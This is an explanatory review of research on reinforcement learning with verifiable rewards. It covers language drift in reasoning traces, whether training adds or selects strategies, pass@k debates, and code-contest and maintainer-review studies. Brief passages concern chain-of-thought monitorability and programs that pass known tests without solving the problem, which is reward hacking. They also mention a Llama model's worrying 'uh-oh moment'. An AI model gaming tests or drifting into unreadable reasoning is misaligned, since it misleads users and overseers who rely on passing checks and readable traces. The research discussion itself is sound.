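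### Three theorems about language drift

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* suggested that outcome rewards might stop favouring readable traces. Sullivan and Koller (2026) formalised this idea in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. Let h be the probabilities of the traces and answers people would write for a prompt. They define language drift as KL(h ‖ p), averaged over prompts. Nobody can compute h, but the proofs need only a few assumptions about it, mainly that every possible text has at least some tiny probability.

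The first theorem is that RLVR permits unbounded drift. The proof uses a model that always writes the trace people are least likely to write, then gives the right answer. Mixing a growing proportion of this model into the starting one never lowers the reward, but the drift grows without limit. The second theorem is that drift under SFT stays below some finite bound, as long as each version of the model predicts the examples at least as well as the version before. The third is that loosening any cap on drift allows a higher reward, so a cap on drift also limits reward.

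The proofs work, but the first theorem is about what a reward permits, and permitting drift is different from causing it. Sullivan and Koller count any sequence of models as an RLVR run if the reward never falls, which includes a single leap from ordinary English to gibberish. Nothing in the theorem makes such a leap likely. They say so themselves, and add that a particular SFT run could drift further than an RLVR run on the same task. (In their experiments, RLVR made traces harder to follow than SFT did for two small models out of three.)

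A finite bound for SFT doesn't guarantee much, either, because it grows with the largest ratio between how likely people are to write a text and how likely the source of the examples is to produce it. If some ordinary sentence is a trillion times rarer in the source than in human writing, the bound is more than a trillion. SFT will also teach a model to write gibberish if that is what the examples contain.

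The third theorem, which seems to imply that developers must choose between readable traces and good performance, depends heavily on the direction of the KL divergence. KL(h ‖ p) is infinite whenever a model never writes something that people sometimes write. People sometimes write wrong answers, so a model that always gives the right answer in perfect English has infinite language drift.

This drift can have little to do with language. Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time, and a model is wrong less often, but its right and wrong answers come with exactly the traces people write in each case. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, its drift is 0.14. At 0.1% the drift is 0.37, and at one in a million it is about 1.06. A cap of 1.1 would reduce this model's reward by less than a millionth, although the theorem still holds. Measured in the other direction, as KL(p ‖ h), even a model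 that was never wrong would be only 0.11 away from people.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that, on a problem people nearly always get wrong, a model that kept writing people's mistaken traces but followed them with correct answers would have to be using the words in a new sense. That seems right, but if a few people do solve the problem, the model could write traces like theirs instead. If nobody does, the reasoning would have to be new, but it could still be in ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller also acknowledge that they don't know how much drift a given gain in reward requires in practice. Their theorem doesn't settle whether keeping traces readable lowers reward enough to matter, which only experiments can show.

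### Why a model's own attempts keep it close

Some evidence also suggests that RLVR tends to change a model less than SFT does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. Some copies learned by SFT and others by GRPO, which used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. The GRPO models improved at the new task and lost almost no ability on unrelated ones, but the SFT models lost a good deal. How much a model forgot depended closely on its KL divergence from the original, measured on the new task, and GRPO reached the same accuracy as SFT with a smaller divergence.

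Shenfeld and colleagues tried two further methods on the chemistry questions to find out whether GRPO's advantage came from training on the model's own attempts or from penalising the failed ones. Training only on the model's own correct attempts, with no penalty for failures, worked much like GRPO. Training on text from people or other models, while penalising wrong answers, worked much like SFT. So GRPO's advantage comes from the model learning from its own attempts.

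Discarding a model's wrong attempts and keeping the correct ones in their original proportions gives the closest distribution to the original, in KL divergence, that is always correct. Under certain conditions, repeated training of this sort provably leads to the always-correct model nearest to the starting point. A vanishingly small KL penalty would lead to the same model, so training a model on its own attempts can act like a KL penalty even when the objective doesn't include one.

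The three-route example shows how this can fail. One condition of the proof is that the network can become a model that is always correct. In the example it can't, because no route works every time and none improves, so the shares keep moving towards the shorthand. The proof also describes idealised rounds of training. The bias that Sinha and colleagues found means that real gradient updates don't necessarily keep correct attempts in their original proportions.

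Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the result holds for the largest models. It also covers only a single training run, and small changes can add up over many runs. Even a model that changes little can become less like a human writer. SFT on solutions written by people might move a model a long way towards human writing, while RLVR moves it a short way in some other direction.

The data a model learns from seems to matter more than whether it learns by imitation or reinforcement. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a model on the output of one that had been through reinforcement learning, the new model forgot no more than the one it imitated. In a toy task with images of digits, they calculated which correct labels were closest to what the network already produced, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning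 did.

Sullivan and Koller try to reconcile this with their view by suggesting that if the original model already solves a task in some of its attempts, the nearest good solution is very close, and the language barely changes. If the task is new to the model, even the nearest solution may be far away, and strange language could accompany the new behaviour. Researchers disagree about how often RLVR takes a model beyond what it could already do, and they mostly argue about it using pass@k.

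### One bit per attempt

Another argument for expecting small changes is that an outcome reward carries very little information. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated how little in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A model with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens can learn at most about 16 bits from seeing which token comes next. This falls to around 3 bits once the model predicts text fairly well, because the next token is then less informative. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit for a whole attempt, which is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens and a hundred times less for one of a million tokens.

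A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds in 1% of attempts, a result provides about 0.08 bits on average, because failure is usually expected.

At three bits per token, Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens come to about 2.2 terabytes. If the model had made eight pass-or-fail attempts at each of its roughly 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts, the rewards would have carried at most 105 kilobytes. That seems too little to teach a model a new way of thinking from scratch.

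Ord notes that these are ceilings on what a model could learn, and that it may learn much less from either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the ceiling for reinforcement learning. Ord's best guess is that scarce information limits the range of tasks a model improves at more than how much it improves at the tasks it practises, since reinforcement learning has produced programs that are superhuman at one game but useless at others.

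Defenders of reinforcement learning reasonably reply that those few bits all concern the task. The reward depends only on whether the attempt worked, whereas much of what a model learns from a web page is the author's phrasing, which doesn't help it solve equations. This would explain why reinforcement learning can produce large gains within a few dozen updates. It would also explain why the method needs a capable model to start from, since a few relevant bits are enough to adjust a model that already knows a language but not to teach it one.

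The three-route example supports the reply. Identifying the best of three routes takes only about 1.6 bits, yet acting on that information changes almost every trace the model writes. So although the information argument gives good reason to doubt that RLVR builds elaborate new methods from nothing, the model's visible behaviour may still change a lot.

The reply can go too far, because the reward depends only on the task but the update also affects the model's wording. Davis and Recht show that a reinforcement learning update has the same form as an SFT update on the model's own attempt, multiplied by a weight that depends on the reward, so it also reinforces any odd phrases in a successful attempt. Over many attempts these accidental changes should mostly cancel out, but they may not cancel completely. A model could therefore learn very little about a task from each attempt while its wording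 changed a lot.

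## Whether reinforcement learning adds new strategies or selects old ones

After RLVR, a model solves more problems on the first attempt. Training may only have made solutions that the base model could already write more frequent, or it may have put together methods that the base model didn't have. Researchers first tested this by giving base models more attempts, and the results mostly suggested that training selects existing strategies.

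### More attempts for the base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared how many problems base models and their RLVR-trained versions could solve within k attempts (pass@k). For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on problems ranging from school arithmetic to AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming and picture-based problems, although the starting models there had already had some fine-tuning.

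Training a model for correct answers can raise its average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. Training raises the first figure to 95% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each, the average rises from 16% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both, but the trained model will solve only the first. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in their data, where training increased both the number of problems the models solved nearly every time and the number they never solved.

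A base model could be reaching some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning traces behind its rarest successes. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, there were 25 problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and 24 of them had at least one sound trace. On AIME 2024, the same was true of five out of six problems, excluding one unclear case. The base model could therefore solve most of these problems through sound reasoning, though it rarely did.

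Unlike reinforcement learning, imitating another model's traces through SFT extended what a model could do in these experiments. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored well above its base model however many attempts each was given.

Pass@k doesn't show where a method came from. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) could trace methods to their source because it pretrained its own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on chosen mathematical text. That text included up to three sets of machine-written solutions in recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 solve problems with short programs in different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 explains the solutions in English. Reinforcement learning on school word problems pushed the models towards a single format, often within one pass through the problems.

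Reinforcement learning didn't always favour the model's most common format. One small model initially wrote OpenMathInstruct1-style programs in 62% of attempts and TinyGSM-style ones in 28%, but training switched it to the TinyGSM style. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model switched to that style instead, even though TinyGSM programs had been more accurate at the start, and overall accuracy fell.

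The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on model size. After pretraining on the same mixture, the small model came to write programs and the larger one English, so the same reward can make solutions more or less like ordinary prose. But a format isn't quite a strategy, since a program and a paragraph can carry out the same calculations in the same order.

If reinforcement learning can only select strategies, it should do badly when the base model has few good ones. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found such a case in Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B began with similarly low scores. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems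 and Llama about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues attribute the gap between Qwen and Llama after reinforcement learning to four habits: checking results, abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. The Qwen base model already did all four more often than Llama. The researchers then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write example traces with these habits. Llama matched Qwen when it was fine-tuned on these traces before reinforcement learning. Traces with only wrong answers worked just as well, but traces of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at 30–35% accuracy. Llama evidently needed examples of how to search for an answer.

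After Llama was given examples of all four habits, it did more checking and backtracking as reinforcement learning went on, and less of the other two. That looks a lot like selection, but the evidence comes from one game, and the counts depended on another model identifying the habits in the text. Such counts can also miss checking that a model no longer writes out. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one solution after another.

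### Getting the trained model's reasoning out of the base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild a trained model's reasoning from its base model. They grouped the sentences in the trained model's traces by the model's internal activity, which gave 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they found a direction that prompts that step when added to the base model's internal activity. The base model then generated the solutions. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the trained model's activity determined which direction to add.

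This steering closed about 76% of the gap between the base and trained models on three sets of maths problems for four models trained by reinforcement learning, while acting on only 5–12% of tokens. On GSM8K, the largest base model scored 69.5% alone and 95.5% with steering, against 97.2% for its trained version. Steering closed only 11% of the gap for four models trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while SFT on another model's traces teaches it new ones. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that a model changes less when it trains on its own attempts.

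The experiment shows that the directions matter, because random ones made the base model worse. But Venhoff and colleagues fitted the directions to the trained model's own choices of token, so the directions may contain some of what the trained model had learned. They also acknowledge that the poor result for SFT might reflect a weakness in how they fitted the directions.

A base model may do better even without steering. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) changed only how they sampled text from the model. They raised the probability of each whole solution to a power and rescaled. With a power of 4, a solution twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

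This method can favour a token that isn't the most likely one at its step. Suppose one opening word leads to a single complete text with a total probability of 0.40, and another leads to two complete texts with probabilities of 0.25 each. The second word is more likely, at 0.50, but the first leads to the most likely complete text. With a power of 2, the first word gets a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and the second gets 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, so the method favours the first.

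Nobody can calculate these weights for every possible text, so Karan and Du approximated them. Their program writes a passage, picks a random point in it, rewrites everything after that point, and tends to keep the version that is more probable under the base model. Without any reward or training, the method nearly matched GRPO on the MATH500 maths problems, in tests on several models of up to 7 billion parameters. It did better than GRPO on programming problems, which GRPO's training hadn't included.

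The result held up less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Base in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. The method raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On AIME 2025, the method scored 13.8%, about the same as always taking the most likely token, while reinforcement learning reached 22.9%.

The rest of the gain need not come from new strategies, because a reward can also select texts that the base model can already write but that Karan and Du's method would make rarer. Their method favours texts that are already likely under the base model, whether or not they work best. In the earlier example with three routes to an answer, the route that worked best started with a share of only 10%, and ten rounds of reward raised it to 94%. If each route were a single text, Karan and Du's method with a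 power of 4 would instead cut its share from 10% to less than 0.1%.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning depends on a few token choices. They had the base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems and substituted the trained model's token only where the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, was enough to raise accuracy to 13.2%. Fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions.

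So the base model can write nearly all of a good solution. But these solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the other 4% is roughly 250 tokens. Choosing those 250 tokens well could take considerable skill, even if the base model might have written each of them.

### Evidence that training adds something

Other researchers think the early experiments stopped too soon or measured the wrong thing. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can let a model solve some problems that its base model doesn't solve even with extensive sampling.

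Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, suspected that lucky guesses had made the base models look better than they were. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. They therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Another language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning in each attempt several times.

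One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained on 17,000 maths problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended. On easier sets the gap was smaller, and on Minerva, which has many physics problems, training didn't help.

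This is a reasonable correction, but it depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues read some of the rejected traces themselves and agreed with the rejections. The judge might still be more likely to accept the long, orderly traces that trained models write than a base model's messier ones. Yue and colleagues had read traces by hand and found sound reasoning behind most of the base model's rare successes. Their sample was tiny, but it suggests guessing isn't the whole explanation.

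Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, because a program has to pass many tests. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat the model it started from on most versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite on the same benchmark with a different pair of models. The training recipe therefore seems to matter, and understanding the strategies that models use in programming contests requires more than pass rates.

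Training might also add a strategy by joining two old ones. Suppose a model can reverse a word and can double every letter in a word, but can't do one after the other. If reinforcement learning teaches it to combine them, it has gained a new ability. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models do learn new skills this way. But their experiments started from a large pretrained model, and Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) point out in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that it is hard to tell whether such a model learned to combine the skills or had seen similar combinations in pretraining.

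### Why pass@k can't settle the question

Both sides use pass@k to decide what a base model can do, but an objection from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes shows a flaw in this test. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps, and the base model takes each one with a probability of 0.1. It will solve the problem once in 10²⁰ attempts on average, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion attempts a second. If training raises the probability of each step to 0.95, the model will solve the problem in 36% of attempts without taking any new kind of step.

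| Probability of each correct step | Success in one attempt | Success within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10²⁰ | practically never |
| 0.5 | about 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 36% | practically always |

Training can seem to add a new strategy when it only makes familiar steps more reliable. A base model that gets each step right 80% of the time can solve the problem at least once in k attempts, so it appears to have the whole solution already. If it gets each step right only half the time, it can fail all k attempts, and training then appears to have added something new. The difference comes from the number of steps and the researcher's choice of k, not from the strategies the model has.

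Whether the complete solution counts as new depends partly on the definition. A beginner at chess already makes every kind of move that a grandmaster makes, but lacks the grandmaster's strategies rather than just using them less often. If anything with a probability above zero counts as old, nothing a language model writes can ever be new. Yue and colleagues admit that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large, but they reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts. That is a good reply for the problems on which it happened, but it doesn't rule out that training sometimes assembles longer solutions that the base model would practically never produce.

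Pass@k also misses new methods on problems the base model can already solve, such as a switch from the 28 sums to the running total. A trained model's pass@k might fall even though it has learned a new method for some problems, if it has also lost the variety of attempts that solved others.

Yue and colleagues have a second piece of evidence that the trained model's solutions aren't new. The solutions had low perplexity under the base model, which means it gave their tokens a high probability on average. But the researchers tested only two AIME problems, and an average can hide a few important tokens that the base model was unlikely to produce. In a solution of 5,000 tokens, giving 20 of them a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.95 raises the perplexity by less than 1%, but makes the complete solution more than 10¹⁹ times less likely.

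The 20-step calculation is just as much a problem for the view that reinforcement learning adds new strategies. A model that succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts will almost never earn a reward on that problem, so outcome rewards can't teach it the solution directly. It has to practise the steps on easier problems first. On a problem with two such steps, it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, which is enough to learn from. If that practice raises its success rate on each step from 0.1 to 0.5, the model will solve about 6% of four-step problems, and it can then train on those and move on to longer ones. So whether training can teach a model a long solution should depend on which problems it practises on and what it could do beforehand. Researchers can test this if they control both.

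### Experiments with known pretraining data

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (not the Yang Yue of the pass@k study) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that each needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of various lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if both its steps and its final answer were correct.

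On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as in the experiments that pointed to selection. But when the models practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could solve occasionally, pass@128 rose both on those and on problems with 15 to 20. Practice on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which they almost never solved, did not produce this gain. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the useful range the model's "edge of competence". They think it explains the conflicting results, because base models have already seen a great deal of the ordinary maths and code on which trained models fail to outperform them given many attempts.

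They also tested whether the models could apply their arithmetic in a new setting, for example moving from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning didn't help if pretraining contained no examples of the new setting, or only 0.1%. With 1%, it worked even on problems with 20 operations, although all the pretraining examples in that setting had only two. Reinforcement learning therefore produced longer solutions than the models had seen in that setting, but only after a small amount of imitation.

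*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyses the question mathematically, using an idealised model in which a network chooses one of a fixed set of skills at each step and only the final result earns a reward. The paper defines the task-advantage ratio as the chance of success if the network chooses a given skill at a given step, divided by the chance of success if it doesn't. Training makes the network choose that skill more often at that step when the ratio is above 1, and less often when it is below 1.

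If the right skill has a clear advantage at every step, training finds the right sequence of skills in a number of updates that grows with the square of the sequence's length. This is much faster than waiting for a complete solution to turn up by chance. In other problems, getting one more step right barely helps until all the others are right. Training time can then grow exponentially with the sequence's length, even though the network already has every skill it needs.

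One of their examples shows how a poor starting point can lead training to a worse strategy. A network writes two digits, each of them 1 or 2. Writing 1, 1 is always correct, writing 2, 2 is correct for half of the prompts, and a mixture is never correct. Suppose the network writes 1 with probability p at each step. If it starts with 1, it succeeds with probability p, because it needs another 1. If it starts with 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Starting with 1 is therefore more likely to succeed only when p is greater than 1/3. Training leads to perfect accuracy if p is initially above 1/3, but if p is initially below 1/3, the network learns to write 2, 2 every time and its accuracy stays at 50%.

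The example is tiny, but it shows how an outcome reward can entrench a method that works only some of the time. It doesn't show whether reinforcement learning can create a new skill, because Barzilai and colleagues assume that the skills are fixed. They justify this assumption partly by citing Yue and colleagues, so their theorems aren't independent support for that view.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies language models trained on chess. The researchers pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on traces made of possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. Because the researchers knew the correct move in each position, they could track its probability through training.

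On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's most probable. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. It also strengthened wrong moves more often there, which helps explain why pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models while pass@1 improved. Shen and colleagues describe the correct moves as "nearly absent" before training. That is a little strong for a single move, since one with a probability of 4% turns up about once in 25 attempts. But a solution that needs five such moves would turn up about once in ten million attempts, so strengthening them could produce a solution that is new in practice.

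More pretraining on human games also made reinforcement learning work better, and the models that predicted human moves best later solved the most puzzles. This may be why larger general-purpose models stopped improving at chess in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025). Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on 1,000 reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 before reinforcement learning made their reasoning much fuller, but their accuracy on puzzles still levelled off at about the same point. Llama had only needed examples of useful habits in Countdown, but the chess models probably lacked knowledge of the game, which a thousand good examples can't supply.

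The clearest case of a new strategy comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues. They pretrained a small transformer on a made-up language in which certain strings of letters shrink to a single letter. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another might turn "bc" into "a". In the pretraining data, rules were always applied one at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens, and the harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within that limit.

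For thousands of updates, the model only got better at using single rules. Then it began to write valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and reused them on other problems. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems even with 1,024 attempts each, while the model trained with reinforcement learning could solve such problems within 16. The shortcuts combine old rules, but the pretraining data contained no such step, so reinforcement learning did considerably more than make an existing solution more frequent.

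Penalising failed attempts was important. When Abdulsalam and colleagues replaced GRPO with SFT on the model's own successful attempts, the model wrote many invalid shortcuts, because SFT trains it to copy everything in a successful attempt, including mistakes that happened not to matter. GRPO also lowers the probability of steps common in failed attempts, and this removed most of the invalid shortcuts.

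Reinforcement learning built these new shortcuts from sequences the model had learned by imitation in pretraining. They appeared reliably only if the pretraining data often showed several shrinking rules applied in a row. When shrinking steps were equally common but more scattered, the model rarely learned to combine them.

The researchers then tried a larger model, Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logical circuits. SFT taught it to remove one gate at a time, and reinforcement learning led it to remove several at once. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for the one-gate method, with 16 attempts, whereas the starting model rarely solved any with 1,024 attempts. It also applied a related shortcut that training had never required, correctly in seven of nine circuits, which makes simple memorisation unlikely. Qwen3-4B may have seen similar simplifications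 in pretraining, though the researchers disguised the gate names to make them harder to recognise.

In both tasks, shortcuts were worth finding because length was limited. With more room, the ordinary steps could have solved the same problems. The new strategies also skip intermediate steps, so the traces are shorter but the reader has more to work out.

All these models are much smaller than the largest ones. Those with fully known pretraining data have at most about a billion parameters, and most of them learned a single artificial task or game. For ordinary language models, comparisons before and after reinforcement learning stop at 32 billion parameters. Outsiders usually can't repeat the comparison on the leading commercial models because they can't sample from the base versions. Pretraining has probably exposed a larger model to more methods already, which leaves less for reinforcement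 learning to add on familiar problems. But developers can also train a larger model for longer and give it harder problems as it improves, and the small models trained this way did go beyond what they could do before.

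## What models learn from code and proofs that a program can check

A small transformer that learns to shrink strings of letters can find shortcuts that nobody taught it, but people have no tradition of shrinking strings to compare it with. People do have long-established ways of programming and doing mathematics, and strong opinions about what good work looks like. A program can also judge a model's attempts most easily in these subjects, so what the model learns depends heavily on what that program checks.

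### What a test suite checks

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. In programming contests, a program must pass hidden tests and stay within limits on time and memory. These limits can rule out a whole method, as in the list problem.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark for changes to existing software, built from real problems that people reported and fixed on GitHub. According to OpenAI, each problem comes with two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and passes on the fixed code. The other should pass on both, so it catches changes that break something else.

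A program can pass all of these tests and still be hard to read, duplicate code already in the project, or work for a reason its author misunderstood. According to AI Beat (2026), a fix that passes might also be brittle, change unrelated files, or come with new tests that wouldn't detect the bug if it returned.

Tests also cover only the inputs that somebody chose. A program that passes a few known tests without solving the problem earns the same reward as a real solution. Developers can make this harder by hiding the tests, adding more of them or generating inputs at random, until the easiest way to pass is to solve the problem. Even perfect tests of a program's outputs would not constrain its style, much as an outcome reward does not constrain the reasoning trace.

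### A slow program to check a fast one

OpenAI used programming contests to compare strategies people had designed with strategies a model had learned. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of the company's o1 model with extra reinforcement learning on programming. OpenAI built it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students.

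People designed a procedure for generating and selecting o1-ioi's programs. They split each problem into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs per subtask. The model also wrote 256 random test inputs for each subtask, and the procedure grouped programs that gave identical outputs on them. It then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the most the rules allowed. The later model o3 had more reinforcement learning and was used without such a procedure.

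| System | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | Percentile | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | not given |
| o1-ioi without the selection procedure | 1807 | 93rd | 156 |
| o1-ioi with the full procedure | 2214 | 98th | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th | 396 |

A gold medal at the IOI took about 360 of 600 points, so o3 would have won one. It evidently didn't need the elaborate procedure, but it also had more training and more recent data, so the scores don't show how much its own strategies contributed. People still played a small part in its IOI result by sampling about a thousand programs per problem and submitting the 50 on which the model had spent the most computing power.

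When it's hard to tell whether an answer is right, o3 often writes one program that is fast enough for the contest and a second that uses brute force, which is slow but hard to get wrong. It then runs both on small inputs and compares their outputs. In OpenAI's published example, the inputs are ten random strings of at most four letters.

Good contestants do this too and call it stress testing, usually with far more than ten random inputs. The procedure that engineers designed for o1-ioi is less like the way a person solves a problem, since no contestant has time to write 10,000 programs and see which ones agree. The engineers chose it because they were designing for a machine that can write programs almost without limit. In this case, reinforcement learning led to a more human method than the one people designed.

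OpenAI's researchers write that o3's strategies emerged from reinforcement learning, but they don't report how often the model cross-checked its programs before that training. Many contest tutorials recommend cross-checking, so reinforcement learning may have sharpened a habit the model had already picked up by imitation. Cross-checking is also useful to anyone who can run code but can't see the hidden tests, so a model might well discover it without having read about it. We can't tell from the contest results which explanation is right.

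Reinforcement learning has not made human-designed procedures obsolete either. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold level at IOI 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Their method closely resembles the one used for o1-ioi. It generates many candidate programs, groups them by behaviour and then ranks them. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system that combines SFT on machine-made reasoning data, reinforcement learning and repeated refinement of its programs. A medal won by a system like these is poor evidence about which kind of training supplied the method.

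### Practice on problems that no person wrote

People write contest problems and may choose ones that suit human methods. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed that influence by having a model write and then solve its own programming tasks.

Each task uses a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, the input is 3 and the output is 7. The model might have to work out the output from the program and the input, find an input that makes the program return 7, or write the program from several examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answer, so no person has to supply the correct answer.

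The model earns rewards both for solving tasks and for proposing them. A proposed task earns nothing if the model always solves it or never does. Otherwise it earns 1 minus the success rate, so a task that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. This favours tasks that the model can only just solve. Tasks of this difficulty are also where reinforcement learning extended the abilities of small models with known pretraining data.

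After this training, which used only code, a general 7-billion-parameter model scored 10.9 points higher on average in mathematics. A version specialised in code gained 15.2 points, going from 3.6 points behind the general model to 0.7 ahead. Other specialist code models gained only 0.65 points in mathematics from ordinary RLVR.

The reasoning traces looked like a programmer's notes. When the model had to find an input, it tried one, worked out what the program would return, and tried another until the output matched. These traces grew the most during training. When it had to predict an output, it went through the program step by step, and when it had to write a program, it often put a plan in the comments between the lines of code. (A Llama model trained in the same way occasionally wrote something that worried the researchers, who called it an "uh-oh moment".)

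Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the models in *Absolute Zero* had already been pretrained on human text and code, including many comments that explain what the next few lines do. They could easily have inherited their familiar habits from that data. Still, training them further without human problems or solutions didn't make their traces strange, at least in training runs of this size.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

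Contestants can throw their programs away when the contest ends, but other people have to read and change most software for years, so code that passes its tests can still be poor work.

METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 patches, or proposed changes, written by AI models (METR, 2026). Maintainers decide which changes a software project accepts. The patches were for three of the projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and most had passed its tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

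The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or change their standards, so METR used 68% rather than 100% as the baseline for the AI patches. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

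Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. These faults fit the argument for divergence better, because no test of a program's outputs would catch them.

But METR didn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't show that rewarding passed tests made the code worse. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, and the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in quality, which suggests that rewarding success doesn't inevitably lead to bad style. The models also had only one attempt, whereas people usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better prompting might solve many of the remaining problems, and all of these models are now at least a year old.

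METR's earlier study was smaller, with one model and 18 tasks, and METR's own staff judged the code. The human-written solutions to those tasks averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the newer study, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

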